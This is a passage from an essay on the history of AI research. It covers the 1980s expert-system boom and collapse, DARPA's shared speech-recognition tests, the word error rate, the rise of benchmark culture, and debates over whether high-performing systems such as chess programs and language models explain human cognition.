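Haigh argues in Communications of the ACM that there was no such winter. His main evidence is the growth of SIGART, the ACM's AI interest group. Its membership roughly doubled between 1969 and 1973, to 1,241, and reached about 3,500 by mid-1978, when one ACM member in eleven belonged to it. The ACM as a whole grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978, so the growth of computing can't explain the increase. The phrase "artificial intelligence" also became steadily more common in books.

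The membership figures are good evidence that interest was growing, but people could join SIGART without a grant. The book counts are weaker evidence, because critics of AI also use the phrase. Neither measures funding. Still, a general collapse in funding would probably have driven away students and researchers, and their numbers rose. Haigh suggests that the story of a winter came from researchers at the few laboratories that had enjoyed ARPA's handshake deals, because they gave the keynote speeches and wrote the memoirs. I find no reason to doubt him about the field's size.

 

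The cuts affected the field's aims more than its size, because those few laboratories were also where researchers had tried to build general machines.

### XCON and the expert-system boom

Expert systems gave AI a commercial product. Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, describes the best-known commercial example, XCON. The Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) sold its VAX computers in many combinations of parts, and somebody had to turn each customer's requirements into a complete parts list for the factory to build from. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon designed XCON to do this, using a programming language that DARPA had helped fund.

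The first version had 480 rules. A made-up rule of this kind is "if the order includes a disk drive but no cable to connect it, add the cable". The program applies whichever rules fit the order, and each change may make further rules apply. To write the rules, a "knowledge engineer" interviews experts, drafts rules and runs them on test cases. When the program makes a mistake, the engineer traces the chain of rules that led to it and asks the experts what to change.

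DEC claimed that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year, though the company had an interest in advertising its technology. A lower estimate of $25 million also circulates. By 1989, DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems. If each cost $100,000 a year, which is only a guess, upkeep would have been about $6 million a year. So XCON probably paid for itself, even if DEC exaggerated the savings a good deal.

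But DEC was unusual in having a very large number of similar decisions to make, precise rules for making them and plenty of computer specialists. Other companies bought expert-system software to replace scarce experts, then found that they had to hire specialists to maintain it, who were also scarce.

XCON was excellent applied engineering. It did not need to resemble a person or know anything outside its subject, and customers had no reason to pay for either.

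### Strategic Computing

Governments joined in, partly out of fear of Japan, which had announced an ambitious "Fifth Generation" computing project. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, a former student of Simon's and a leading promoter of expert systems, warned that the United States could lose computing as it had lost television manufacturing. In 1983 DARPA announced the Strategic Computing programme and planned to spend $1 billion on it over ten years. DARPA promised the Air Force an assistant for pilots, the Army a self-driving vehicle and the Navy a battle-management system. About 60 per cent of the money was for industry.

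The National Research Council gives figures for all federal spending on AI research, in millions of dollars:

| | 1984 | 1986 | 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic research | 44.1 | 81.5 | 86 |
| Applied research outside Strategic Computing | 12.5 | 54.5 | 73 |
| Strategic Computing (all counted as applied) | 49 | 116 | 115 |
| Total | 105.6 | 252 | 274 |
| Applied share of the total | 58% | 68% | 69% |

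About three-quarters of the increase in funding between 1984 and 1988 went to applied research. Classifying Strategic Computing as applied explains only part of the shift, because the applied share of all other funding rose from 22 to 46 per cent. Spending on basic research also nearly doubled, so applied work did not take money from it, though it may well have drawn away some of its researchers. Haigh mentions a job market so frenzied that a few months of AI experience could secure a well-paid position.

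These categories are somewhat arbitrary, and "basic" research would include work unrelated to minds, such as a theorem about search, as well as a comparison of a program with a student. The figures therefore support the claim that funders favoured useful systems, but they can't show what happened to the aim of explaining minds.

### The collapse

At a conference panel in 1984, Drew McDermott of Yale described a worst case in which, five years later, the self-driving vehicles would fail, the start-ups would close, and everyone would hurriedly rename their research to avoid the words "artificial intelligence". Most of this happened. DARPA gave up on its autonomous land vehicle at the end of 1987 and later shifted its attention to high-performance computing for scientific calculation. Companies that sold expensive machines for running Lisp, the main AI programming language, lost their market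 to cheaper general-purpose workstations.

Research grants became harder to get, which hurt graduate students and postdoctoral researchers most, and combined attendance at AI conferences fell from its 1986 peak until about 1999, as Haigh reports in Communications of the ACM. DARPA's budget for basic information sciences, which included some AI, fell from $35 million in 1991 to $22 million in 1996.

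Expert systems outlasted the boom. A survey published in 1997 estimated that more than 12,000 stand-alone systems were in use, and programmers went on writing much the same kind of rules under the name "business logic". The AI winter therefore did much more harm to AI as a research field than to the products the field had already created.

It also made symbolic AI less dominant. Haigh thinks the loss of faith in the old methods left room for robots without central models, probabilistic reasoning and neural networks. Langley saw the same years as a time of fragmentation. Both may be right, since researchers who no longer agree on a method can try more of them but have a harder time combining their results.

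### Companies take over

Company money helped neural networks return to favour. In 2009 Geoffrey Hinton and two graduate students spent a few months at Microsoft and matched the performance of a speech recogniser the company had developed for over a decade. Another of Hinton's students took the method to Google, which soon put it on Android phones. After a neural network won the ImageNet competition in 2012, technology companies began hiring university researchers in large numbers.

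Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson measured how far AI research had shifted towards industry in *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (2023). About 21 per cent of new AI PhDs went into industry in 2004 and almost 70 per cent in 2020. Industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11 per cent in 2010 to 96 per cent in 2021. The share of papers at leading conferences with an industry co-author rose much less, from 22 per cent in 2000 to 38 per cent in 2020. Universities still did much of the research but had almost stopped building the largest models.

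Cost was the main reason industry came to produce most notable AI models. Stanford University's AI Index for 2024 estimated that the computation used to train the original transformer in 2017 cost about $900, while the computation for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, cost about $78 million. A university department could easily afford the first sum but not the second. The 2025 edition attributed nearly 90 per cent of the notable models of 2024 to industry, up from 60 per cent the year before, although universities still produced the most highly cited research.

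The expert-system market of the 1980s narrowed the field by rewarding specialized systems, but industry's later dominance did not. A company that spends heavily on training a model wants to sell it to as many customers as possible, so it has a strong reason to make one model that does many things. Commercial incentives now favor the breadth that most of the critics had wanted.

Companies have less reason to pay for open-ended science or to share it. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had begun delaying some papers on generative AI by six months. That October, Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI division, including some at the fundamental research laboratory that Yann LeCun had founded. In November, LeCun announced that he was leaving to start a company.

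### Whether money followed success

Funders may have mostly backed methods that already worked, in which case their money sped up changes that would have happened anyway.

Deep learning supports the objection well. Hinton's group matched Microsoft's recogniser and won the ImageNet contest before the great wave of investment, after neural networks had been out of fashion for two decades. Expert systems partly support it, since researchers had built DENDRAL, which worked out the structure of chemical compounds, and MYCIN before investors arrived. Large sums also could not make poor methods work. In the 1980s Doug Lenat, a former Stanford researcher, set out to give a computer common sense by writing down everyday knowledge by hand. According to Haigh in Communications of the ACM, his Cyc project got more than $500 million from an industrial consortium. Its collection has since grown to 30 million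 rules, but it never became the self-teaching machine Lenat had planned. Cyc also shows that sponsors in the 1980s sometimes funded projects with broad aims.

Speech recognition is harder to fit into either account. Jim and Janet Baker developed their statistical system under DARPA's programme, took the idea to IBM and left in 1979 because they thought the company was too slow to sell anything. They founded Dragon Systems in 1982 and survived on custom work, early products and government contracts until they began selling a continuous dictation program in 1997. Public and private money had supported the method for about 25 years before it led to a popular product. The National Research Council concluded that nobody could have predicted this outcome, and that funders should therefore support competing approaches.

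AI research also benefited from money spent by people who weren't interested in AI. IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence* notes that the cheap computers that displaced expert systems later gave neural-network researchers the computing power they needed. The ImageNet winners trained their network on graphics chips, which had become cheap largely because people bought them to play video games.

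The objection also takes for granted what it means for a method to work. XCON worked because DEC could use it to fill orders. Newell and Simon's comparison of GPS with a student's commentary also worked, as a test of a theory of that student's thinking, but it produced nothing DEC could use. Funders who pay for success pay for the kind they can use, and few funders of AI had any use for a correct theory of how people solve logic problems.

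Even so, funding doesn't explain the decline of that kind of work within AI well. If Newell remembered correctly, few people were doing it even in the 1950s, and references to psychology began to fall several years before the Mansfield Amendment. Funders had much more influence on the turn to specialised systems in the 1970s and 1980s, as Hart's career and the federal budgets suggest, and on the return to general systems.

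It has become harder to tell whether funding follows success or causes it, because neural networks, the leading method, now improve as companies spend more on them. They attracted their first large investments by outperforming better-funded methods. Since then, they have had far more computation than any alternative, and nobody has spent a comparable amount testing a different approach.

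## How shared tests became the measure of progress

Funders who want to pay for methods that work need a way to tell which ones do. DARPA lacked one in the 1970s, and when it ended its speech programme, no one was sure whether Carnegie Mellon's system had met its targets. When the agency returned to speech recognition in the mid-1980s, it first decided how systems would be tested. Most AI researchers later adopted the same approach and came to treat a better score on a shared test as the main sign of progress.

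### The common task method

Speech recognition had a poor reputation by then. John Pierce of Bell Laboratories, who had chaired the ALPAC review of machine translation, wrote in 1969 that its appeal to funders was perhaps like that of "schemes for turning water into gasoline". Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, credit two DARPA managers with the remedy. Allen Sears proposed it in 1985, and Charles Wayne, who had just arrived from the National Security Agency, organised the first competition in 1987. The method has four parts:

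1. *A defined task.* In the first tests, programs had to transcribe spoken sentences that used a vocabulary of about 1,000 words.
2. *Shared training data.* Every team could develop its program on the same collection of recordings and transcripts.
3. *Hidden test data.* The organisers held back other recordings until the test. A program that had merely memorised its training sentences would do badly on these.
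4. *An automatic score.* A computer compared each program's output with the correct transcript and counted the mistakes.

The winner would get the grant, but all the teams had to share their methods. A 2011 AAAS talk abstract describes the scheme's original purpose as "an attempt to ensure against fraud".

DARPA was already designing the tests during the AI boom, perhaps because speech researchers had a worse record than most. Pallett's *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests* traces the plans to a Strategic Computing document of December 1985, and federal spending on AI was still rising in 1988. These dates don't quite fit Koch and Peterson's account of the method as a response to the AI winter.

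### Word error rate

The standard score in speech recognition is the *word error rate*:

word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) ÷ number of words in the correct transcript

A substitution is a wrong word in place of the right one, a deletion is a missing word, and an insertion is an extra word. If somebody says "list the ships that left the port on Monday" and the program produces "list ships that left the sport on a Monday", it has deleted the first "the", substituted "sport" for "port", and inserted "a".

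| Correct transcript | Program's output | Error |
|---|---|---|
| list | list | |
| the | | Deletion |
| ships that left the | ships that left the | |
| port | sport | Substitution |
| on | on | |
| | a | Insertion |
| Monday | Monday | |

The correct transcript has nine words, so the word error rate is (1 + 1 + 1) ÷ 9, or 33 per cent. The program got seven of the nine words right, or 78 per cent. The two figures add up to more than 100 per cent because the extra word counts as an error. Without that penalty, a developer could improve the score by having the program guess several words for every sound.

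Making the scores comparable took a surprising amount of work. A system built by BBN, a research company, treated "San Diego" as two words, while the official word list treated it as one, so a perfect transcription could count as two errors. Pallett's *Selected Test Material, Test and Scoring Procedures* describes how the National Bureau of Standards wrote common scoring software and required every team to use the same word list.

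The software also has to infer which mistakes the recogniser made, by finding the set of changes with the lowest total penalty that turns the correct transcript into the output. These estimates can be very inaccurate for a poor system. In one simulation that Pallett reports, a very poor recogniser missed 26.9 per cent of the words, but the software put the figure at 0.16 per cent because it had paired missing words with wrongly inserted ones and counted them as substitutions. For the best systems of the time, the estimates were nearly exact.

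All words count equally, so if the speaker says "the ship did not leave on Monday", a program that drops "the" and one that drops "not" each make one error in seven words.

### Rules against statistics

According to Koch and Peterson, the 1987 competition was between a rule-based system from Carnegie Mellon and a statistical system from BBN. BBN's system used hidden Markov models, as IBM's recogniser did, and won narrowly, to everyone's surprise. DARPA invited five more teams the following year, and the statistical approach won decisively.

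The official records make the first result look less impressive. Pallett reports that in March 1987 the two systems were tested on different recordings. BBN's system had 100 sentences from four people whose voices it had been trained on, while Carnegie Mellon's had the harder task of recognising 100 sentences from ten people it had not been trained on. Pallett also admits that some teams had fitted their grammars to a set of sentences that included the test material. Three people visited both laboratories to read sentences aloud, which was closer to a common test. That October the organisers gave both kinds of system the same 100 sentences, along with other recordings that differed. In June 1988 they gave both the same full test of 300 sentences from twelve speakers.

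The March 1987 contest therefore showed little about rules and statistics, but the later results persuaded people to build different systems. By April 1988 Carnegie Mellon was reporting scores for SPHINX, a new system that also used hidden Markov models.

Koch and Peterson think the tests succeeded where years of argument had failed because they required so little agreement. The founders of AI never agreed on what intelligence is, and linguists and engineers didn't agree on what a theory of speech should look like. But they could all agree that one transcript had fewer mistakes than another. The tests also let sponsors follow progress from year to year. *1998 Broadcast News Benchmark Test Results* (Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues, 1998) reports a lowest error rate of 13.5 per cent on news broadcasts, down from 16.2 per cent the year before.

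### What the score leaves out

Two scoring reports from ISIP, a university speech-research group, show how little anyone can learn from the score alone. Each covers 2,715 words of correct transcript.

| | ISIP, first report | ISIP, second report |
|---|---|---|
| Substitutions | 368 | 287 |
| Deletions | 28 | 27 |
| Insertions | 165 | 125 |
| Total errors | 561 | 439 |
| Word error rate | 20.7% | 16.2% |

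The second result is clearly better, and most of the improvement came from fewer substitutions. The numbers don't show whether the cause was better training data, a better model of pronunciation or a lucky choice of settings. ISIP's *NIST Scoring* explains that the standard software can also list which words a program confused with which. That helps a developer find the mistakes, but somebody still has to work out what caused them, and doing so earns no credit in the competition.

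Suppose one team builds a program on a correct theory of how people pick out a voice in a noisy room, and the program gets 14.0 per cent of words wrong. Another team tries 500 combinations of settings, keeps the best, and gets 13.8 per cent wrong without knowing why. The second team has the better score, so if grants depend on the score, the first team would be wise to spend the next year trying settings as well.

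The same thing can happen in an established science. Since 1994 biologists have held a regular contest to predict the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Google DeepMind's program AlphaFold did so well in it that two of its developers shared a Nobel Prize in 2024. Contestants had to predict only the final shape, and Koch and Peterson point out that biologists were no closer to understanding how a protein folds into it. François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, made the point more generally in an interview with them: "we're not doing science here. We're doing engineering."

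### Life before and after benchmarks

For *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues interviewed 26 language-processing researchers about how their field had changed. The older ones remembered a small community where everyone knew each other and DARPA provided "patient money" without asking for specific results. Researchers demonstrated their programs on toy problems, and one recalled that the measure of performance was "Oh my God it does that?"

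McCarthy used the phrase "look ma, no hands" disease for researchers' habit of showing off a result without identifying a mechanism. Cohen's survey of 1990 conference papers found that most still didn't demonstrate performance systematically. With benchmarks, authors could no longer impress people with one well-chosen example, but a table of scores didn't identify a mechanism either.

The old arrangement probably couldn't have lasted, because it relied on people knowing whose work to trust, and the number of authors at the field's main conferences grew from 715 in 1980 to 17,829 in 2022. One interviewee said "the climb started" after the release of the Penn Treebank in 1993. Another recalled that Anthony Tether, who became DARPA's director in 2001, wanted to see the metrics every year.

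*Targeting the Benchmark* (Schlangen, 2020) describes the routine that followed. One group publishes a task and a dataset, argues that the task is hard, and reports a simple model's score. Other groups then beat that score.

The interviewees disagreed sharply about whether this had been good for the field. Some missed the willingness to fund strange ideas. Others thought shared tests had brought people together and freed the field from elegant techniques that didn't work. Almost all now considered benchmarks inadequate. One said a typical paper has to "get another 2%". Another found it hard to publish papers with ideas in them at the main conferences, and a third described linguists who had left because they felt alienated by the focus on machine learning. Church and Kordoni (2022) similarly complain in *Emerging Trends* that chasing the top score squeezes out work with other disciplines.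 Kogkalidis and Chatzikyriakidis (2024) go further in *On Tables with Numbers, with Numbers*, arguing that such tables contribute nothing to knowledge.

These are the memories of 26 people, some of whom the researchers found through other interviewees, so they can't show how common each opinion is. The account of the early years is more reliable because the senior interviewees described that period in much the same way.

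### What the tests made possible

Researchers disliked being tested at first. Mark Liberman, a linguist who had worked at Bell Laboratories, told Koch and Peterson that a colleague compared it to being back in first grade. But once researchers had the data and the scoring program, they could test an idea whenever they liked. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), who are mostly critical of benchmarks, write in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that people went from getting results twice a year to getting them every hour.

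Shared data also let outsiders compete. A small group without a famous supervisor or its own recordings could download the training set and beat a large laboratory, and nobody could dismiss the result as a matter of taste. The AAAS abstract suggests that these lower barriers, along with faster communication, may have been the most important effect. Sparck Jones (2001), in *Automatic language and information processing*, was more cautious, noting the claim that DARPA's evaluations had significantly raised performance but adding that such laboratory tests rest on very strong assumptions.

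Neural networks are the best example of outsiders succeeding, as they were out of favour when one won the ImageNet contest in 2012 by about 11 percentage points. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the machine learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson says that overcoming the stigma took striking results on a test everyone understood, and that without such tests the change might have come many years later, if at all. Some of Gururaja's interviewees drew the opposite lesson. They blamed the benchmark culture for the lack of funding for neural networks until 2011, because funders wouldn't support ideas that didn't score well immediately.

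Both can be right. With a shared test, researchers can judge an unpopular method fairly as soon as it starts to outperform the others, but the test doesn't help people who need ten years to get the method to that point.

### From many methods to one

Koch and Peterson argue that benchmarks later narrowed the field to a "monoculture", in which nearly everyone builds larger neural networks. They conducted 45 interviews, read archives, and analysed about 90,000 papers from 14 leading conferences between 1993 and 2018. They searched the papers for terms associated with five approaches and estimated how quickly new papers on each were appearing. Until 2012 several approaches competed, and each was popular for a time. Papers on neural networks multiplied from 2013, while the numbers for the other approaches stayed roughly level and so made up a shrinking share of the fast-growing field.

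They attribute the change partly to the incentives of individual researchers. If a paper needs a record score, the safest plan is to modify the current record-holder slightly. Larger networks trained on more data also scored better quite reliably, and the companies that could afford them had little reason to risk trying anything else. A scientist at Apple told them that the gains from adding data and computation might diminish, "but at least you are guaranteed".

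Researchers used benchmarks for 25 years before the field narrowed, which makes it harder to argue that benchmarks caused the narrowing. Koch and Peterson answer that other standards still counted in those years. Pat Langley, the first editor of the field's first journal, asked for papers that evaluated programs theoretically and psychologically as well as by experiment. Computers were also too slow, and data too scarce, for any one approach to do much better than the others. On this account, benchmarks narrowed the field only once there was a method that more spending could reliably improve.

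This seems plausible, but counts of papers can't establish it. Researchers also converge on a method because it works, and they might have done so after 2012 without leaderboards. Separating the two causes would require a comparable field that had neural networks but no benchmarks.

The narrowing was also in researchers' methods, not in what their machines could do. Koch and Peterson say that the monoculture brought AI closer to its original dream of a general machine than free exploration had. Test scores helped researchers build intelligence even though nobody was paying them to explain it. Koch and Peterson suggest that commercial demand for automated customer service did more to help machines pass the Turing test than any theory of the mind.

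### What a score can show

As programs improved, researchers began to present benchmarks as tests of general ability. ImageNet, in which a program sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, became a measure of machine vision. GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation) combines results from several language tasks into one score.

Raji and colleagues compare such tests to a museum in a Sesame Street book that claims to contain everything in the whole wide world but has a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside. They don't object to the original speech tests, because anyone could check whether the recordings resembled the job the program was meant to do. But nobody can check this for "language understanding" in general. They argue that anyone designing a serious test of it would choose tasks systematically or from a theory of the ability, whereas the makers of these benchmarks mostly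 used what was easily available.

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, approach the problem through the theory of psychological tests. A person's score on an intelligence test shows how well they solved particular puzzles. A psychologist needs further assumptions, and evidence for each, to conclude anything about the person's general ability. Freiesleben and Zezulka apply the same reasoning to ImageNet, where broader claims based on a model's score are harder to support.

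| What someone might conclude from an ImageNet score | What the evidence shows |
|---|---|
| The program will do as well on new photographs collected in the same way | On a re-created test set, programs did about 11 to 14 per cent worse, but their order stayed the same |
| It will do as well on other image tests | Scores often fall sharply, but the order is mostly stable |
| It is that good at recognising images in general | Doubtful, since about a fifth of the photographs have more than one reasonable label and the test accepts only one |

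The contest's scoring rule also causes problems. It allows five guesses per photograph, so for a picture of a miniature schnauzer, a program that answers "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" gets full marks, while one that names two other kinds of schnauzer and the street sign behind the dog gets none.

Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet supports claims about which program is better, but not about how good any program is. Comparing programs is enough to track engineering progress.

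*Position* (2026) is more critical, arguing that which method wins often depends on the choice of test, and that random variation between training runs can be larger than the reported improvement. The two assessments can both be right because the ImageNet studies compared well-known programs, some of them years apart, whereas many papers report a gain of a fraction of a point over the best recent result. The gaps between programs also shrank when experts gave ImageNet photographs several labels each. A lead of 0.2 points may therefore not be evidence of a better method, though a lead of 11 points, like the one in 2012, is good evidence.

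Large language models have since become far more general than the systems Raji's team discussed, so the benchmarks were a useful guide. But the team's argument about evidence still holds, because the best reason to call these models general is that people use them successfully for thousands of different tasks, most of which were not in GLUE.

### Tests that reward explanation

A few organisers have tried scoring something other than accuracy. An early alternative was the *learning curve*, a graph of a program's accuracy against the number of examples it has seen. If one program reaches 90 per cent accuracy after 100 examples and another needs 10,000, the graph shows which is closer to the way people learn. Koch and Peterson say that tables of final scores have largely replaced such graphs. The BabyLM challenge, which began in 2023, revives the idea by limiting each entrant to at most 100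 million words of training text, roughly as many as a child meets by early adolescence. A model that does well under this limit may still not learn as a child does, but it can't succeed by training on far more text than a child meets.

Freiesleben and Zezulka also mention benchmarks in psychology and neuroscience that compare programs directly with nature. One from 2018 scores neural networks by how well their internal activity predicts recordings from the visual system of monkeys. It rewards resemblance to a brain, which is closer to Newell and Simon's standard than to DARPA's. But as with earlier tests, a team can raise the score by trying hundreds of networks without understanding either the best network or the monkey's visual system.

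A shared test can also bear on a scientific question when no one does well on it. In 2017 sociologists gave competitors data from a survey that had followed more than 4,200 families for 15 years, and asked them to predict how the children's lives were going at 15. None of the 160 models predicted these outcomes accurately. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best score for predicting material hardship was 0.23. The outcomes themselves may be hard to predict, although Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that the survey may have been too small or missed something important.

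The most direct approach is to score explanations themselves. An organiser could ask entrants to predict what a program will do when one of its parts is disabled, then disable the part and see who was right. A correct account of the mechanism should help entrants much more than a record of the program's past scores. Anthropic's researchers ran a similar test, though not as a contest, on their account of how Claude completes the sentence about Dallas.

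To score a description of a mechanism, rather than the predictions it makes, researchers need to know the correct mechanism. In 2023 researchers at DeepMind released Tracr, a tool that converts a simple human-written program into the weights of a transformer. Because the program's author knows how the resulting network works, researchers can check whether an interpretability method finds the right mechanism. But these networks are smaller and tidier than trained ones, so a method that passes may still fail on a commercial language model, where nobody knows the correct mechanism.

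## Whether a system that performs well explains natural intelligence

If researchers worked out the whole mechanism of a commercial language model, they would understand that one machine but still wouldn't know whether people do the same tasks in a similar way. If building a machine that does a task well is enough to explain how people do it, engineers have been explaining minds all along, and nobody abandoned the question of how minds work. Otherwise, engineers could build a machine that does everything people do without advancing our understanding of human psychology.

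### Marr's three levels

The usual way to divide up the problem comes from David Marr, who studied vision at MIT. In *Vision* (1982), he distinguished three levels for describing anything that processes information. The *computational* level is what the system works out and why, the *algorithmic* level is the procedure it follows, and the *implementational* level is the hardware that carries it out. For example, a cash register adds up prices. Its procedure is to add digits from right to left and carry, and its hardware may be gears or a chip.

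Agreement at the first level establishes very little about the second. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) explains this with the example of sorting. Suppose Anna and Ben each have ten numbered cards to lay out in a row, lowest first. Each time, Anna finds the lowest card left in her pile and adds it to the end of her row. Ben takes the top card from his pile each time and inserts it where it belongs in his row, comparing it with the highest card first and working down.

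| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons if the pile is already in order | 45 | 9 |
| Comparisons if the pile is in reverse order | 45 | 45 |
| The row if someone stops them halfway | The five lowest cards | The first five cards from the pile, sorted |

Anna and Ben always finish with the same row, so nobody could distinguish their procedures by looking only at the results. Timing or interrupting them would soon reveal the difference.

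Van Rooij and colleagues add that brains, computers or even water pipes could carry out either procedure. The number of possible theories is therefore the number of procedures multiplied by the number of ways to build each one. Measuring times and interruptions rules out some of these theories, but never all.

### Chess as the fruit fly of AI

John McCarthy hoped that chess would serve AI as the fruit fly, *Drosophila*, had served genetics, a comparison he took from the Soviet mathematician Alexander Kronrod. Fruit flies are cheap and breed quickly, and geneticists could apply what they learned from them widely. Chess was also cheap to study, and it had exact rules and a numerical rating system for skill.

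The historian Nathan Ensmenger took the comparison more seriously than most in *Is Chess the Drosophila of Artificial Intelligence?* (2012). Choosing the fruit fly had influenced which questions geneticists asked, and he argues that choosing chess did the same to AI. The choice of chess led programmers to concentrate on *minimax* search, a procedure that rates each move by the opponent's most damaging reply. If the replies to one move lead to positions scored at +5 and −2, and the replies to another lead to +1 and 0, the program chooses the second move because its worst outcome is 0 rather than −2.

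A minimax program plays better when it looks further ahead, so a faster computer improves it without anyone having a new idea about chess. Some early programmers tried to make their programs consider only promising moves, as people do. In the 1970s the most successful programs instead examined every legal move to a certain depth. Regular tournaments encouraged the change, and programmers had little reason to work on a theory that might lose them games.

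IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could examine about 200 million positions a second. People clearly don't play like that. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot had asked players to think aloud about positions, and found that grandmasters didn't consider many more moves than ordinary experts but chose better ones. In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon showed players a position from a real game for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it. A master placed about 16 pieces correctly and a beginner about four. When the pieces were placed at random, the master did hardly better than the beginner.

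Chase and Simon concluded that chess masters remember positions by recognising familiar groups of pieces. A computer stores a random position as easily as a real one, so a test of memory for positions distinguishes Deep Blue from a grandmaster, even though both choose excellent moves. After Deep Blue's match, McCarthy wrote that computer chess had developed much as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time breeding flies to race, producing some science but mainly "very fast fruit flies".

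AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, may be a better source of ideas about people. In 2022 Thomas McGrath and colleagues could read many human chess concepts from the activity of its network, although it had never seen a human game. These concepts are probably useful to any strong player because of how chess works. But AlphaZero searches tens of thousands of positions a second, so it may not use the concepts it shares with grandmasters in the same way they do.

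Deep Blue showed that a machine can play world-class chess without human judgement about which moves deserve attention. That refuted a common belief about what chess requires, but it didn't explain how Kasparov played.

### Chomsky's objection and Norvig's reply

In 1957 Noam Chomsky compared two strings of words, "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" and "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless". Presumably nobody had ever said either, so he reasoned that any statistical model would rule both out on the same grounds. Yet English speakers can tell that only the first is grammatical. According to *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026), linguists concluded that only formal rules could describe the structure of language.

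The argument holds for a model that only counts whole sequences, but other statistical models can estimate the probability of sequences that are not in their training data. In 2000 the computer scientist Fernando Pereira tried one that sorted words into classes, and it gave Chomsky's first sentence a probability about 200,000 times that of the second.

Chomsky had a deeper objection to treating accurate prediction as scientific success. At a symposium at MIT in 2011, he complained that some researchers had adopted a notion of success that was new in the history of science, "approximating unanalyzed data". In an interview the next year, he imagined replacing a physics department with endless videos of what happens outside the window and a computer that learns to predict the next scene. The computer might predict it better than any physicist could, but nobody would have discovered a law of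 motion.

Peter Norvig replied to Chomsky in *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning* (2011). He agreed that engineering success isn't the goal of science, but thought it was evidence that a model had got something right. He also doubted that language obeys the kind of simple laws Chomsky wanted. For example, he counted letters in a huge collection of English text and found that "ie" is more common than "ei" even after "c", contrary to the spelling rule "i before e except after c". He admitted that nobody can understand a model with billions of parameters by reading them one at a time, but said researchers can study where it succeeds, where it fails and how much data it needs.

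Norvig's last suggestion is good, and much of the later research on language models follows it. His spelling example also supports Chomsky a little, because the counts are more accurate than the rule but don't explain why English has this pattern. Explaining that requires the history of the words, many of which came from Latin and French.

### What a language model can refute

Unlike IBM's recogniser of the 1980s, modern language models can make a verb agree with a distant subject. But the probability a model gives a sentence also depends on how common its words are. Futrell and Mahowald note that for this reason GPT-2, an early language model, makes the ungrammatical "Snails died the old" about 64 times more probable than "The ancient crustaceans expired". To test agreement, researchers therefore compare sentences that differ in only one word, such as "The keys to the cabinet are on the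 table" and the same sentence with "is".

GPT-2 always gave the correct verb a higher probability than the incorrect one after plural subjects, and did so in 79 per cent of cases after singular subjects. People choose the right verb in such sentences about 85 per cent of the time. Because the model might have memorised similar sentences, another group trained networks on text in which the subject always stood directly next to its verb. These networks still gave a higher probability to the verb that agreed with the subject when other words separated the two, although their training text contained no such sentences.

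In *Modern Language Models Refute Chomsky's Approach to Language* (2023), the psychologist Steven Piantadosi argued that language models had discredited the idea that language depends on inborn grammatical principles. *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023) replied that an ornithologist has little to gain from studying jet engines, even though jets and birds both fly. Other critics compare neural networks to Ptolemy's epicycles, the circles moving on circles that ancient astronomers used to predict the movements of the planets. Enough epicycles can reproduce almost any path, so astronomers could not learn from their fit why the planets move as they do.

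Piantadosi and his critics are partly arguing about different claims. Large language models refute the claim that no learner could acquire grammar without inborn grammatical rules, because one counterexample is enough, however little it resembles a child. They suggest how children might learn but don't show that children learn that way. The models are also trained on vastly more language than a child hears, so Chomsky's followers can still defend the more modest claim that no learner could acquire grammar from a child's input without inborn rules, and can say that this is what they always meant.

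### Whether hard problems force similar solutions

Futrell and Mahowald think language models are more than counterexamples. They rely on the *contravariance principle*, which Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins proposed in 2021. An easy problem such as sorting cards has many solutions, but few procedures can meet all the constraints of a hard problem, so two systems that solve it are likely to have something in common.

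Vision is their best example. In 1959 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel discovered that cells in an early stage of the visual system respond to edges. Bruno Olshausen and David Field showed in 1996 that an artificial network develops similar edge detectors if it is trained to represent pictures accurately while keeping most of its units inactive. Yamins and colleagues later found that networks trained to recognise objects also resemble later stages of the primate visual system. The resemblance is much more informative because nobody had trained these networks to imitate a brain.

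The computational linguist Philip Resnik, in *Are language models models?*, doubts that a system that performs well at language explains how people use it. Using Marr's levels, he concludes that calling language models cognitive models is clearly wrong at the level of hardware, poorly motivated at the level of procedure and problematic at the computational level. He imagines aliens who learn to write by reading everything people have ever written, and sees no reason to expect their brains to work like ours. Similar abilities can rely on different mechanisms. Sharks and dolphins both catch prey, for example, but some sharks detect electric fields and dolphins use echoes.

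Futrell and Mahowald replied to Resnik and the other commentators in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026). They wrote that scientists who were dolphins would learn a great deal from a supply of sharks whose brains were easy to examine. The dolphins would have to ask which parts of their own method are necessary for hunting and which are peculiar to dolphins. This is a good reason to study language models, but in giving it Futrell and Mahowald give up the claim that models and people use the same procedure, since a difference between shark and dolphin would be just as interesting as a similarity.

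The contravariance principle also has a weakness when people apply it to language. It is hard to count how many procedures could solve a problem when we know of only two kinds of system that have solved it.

### Where the models and people part

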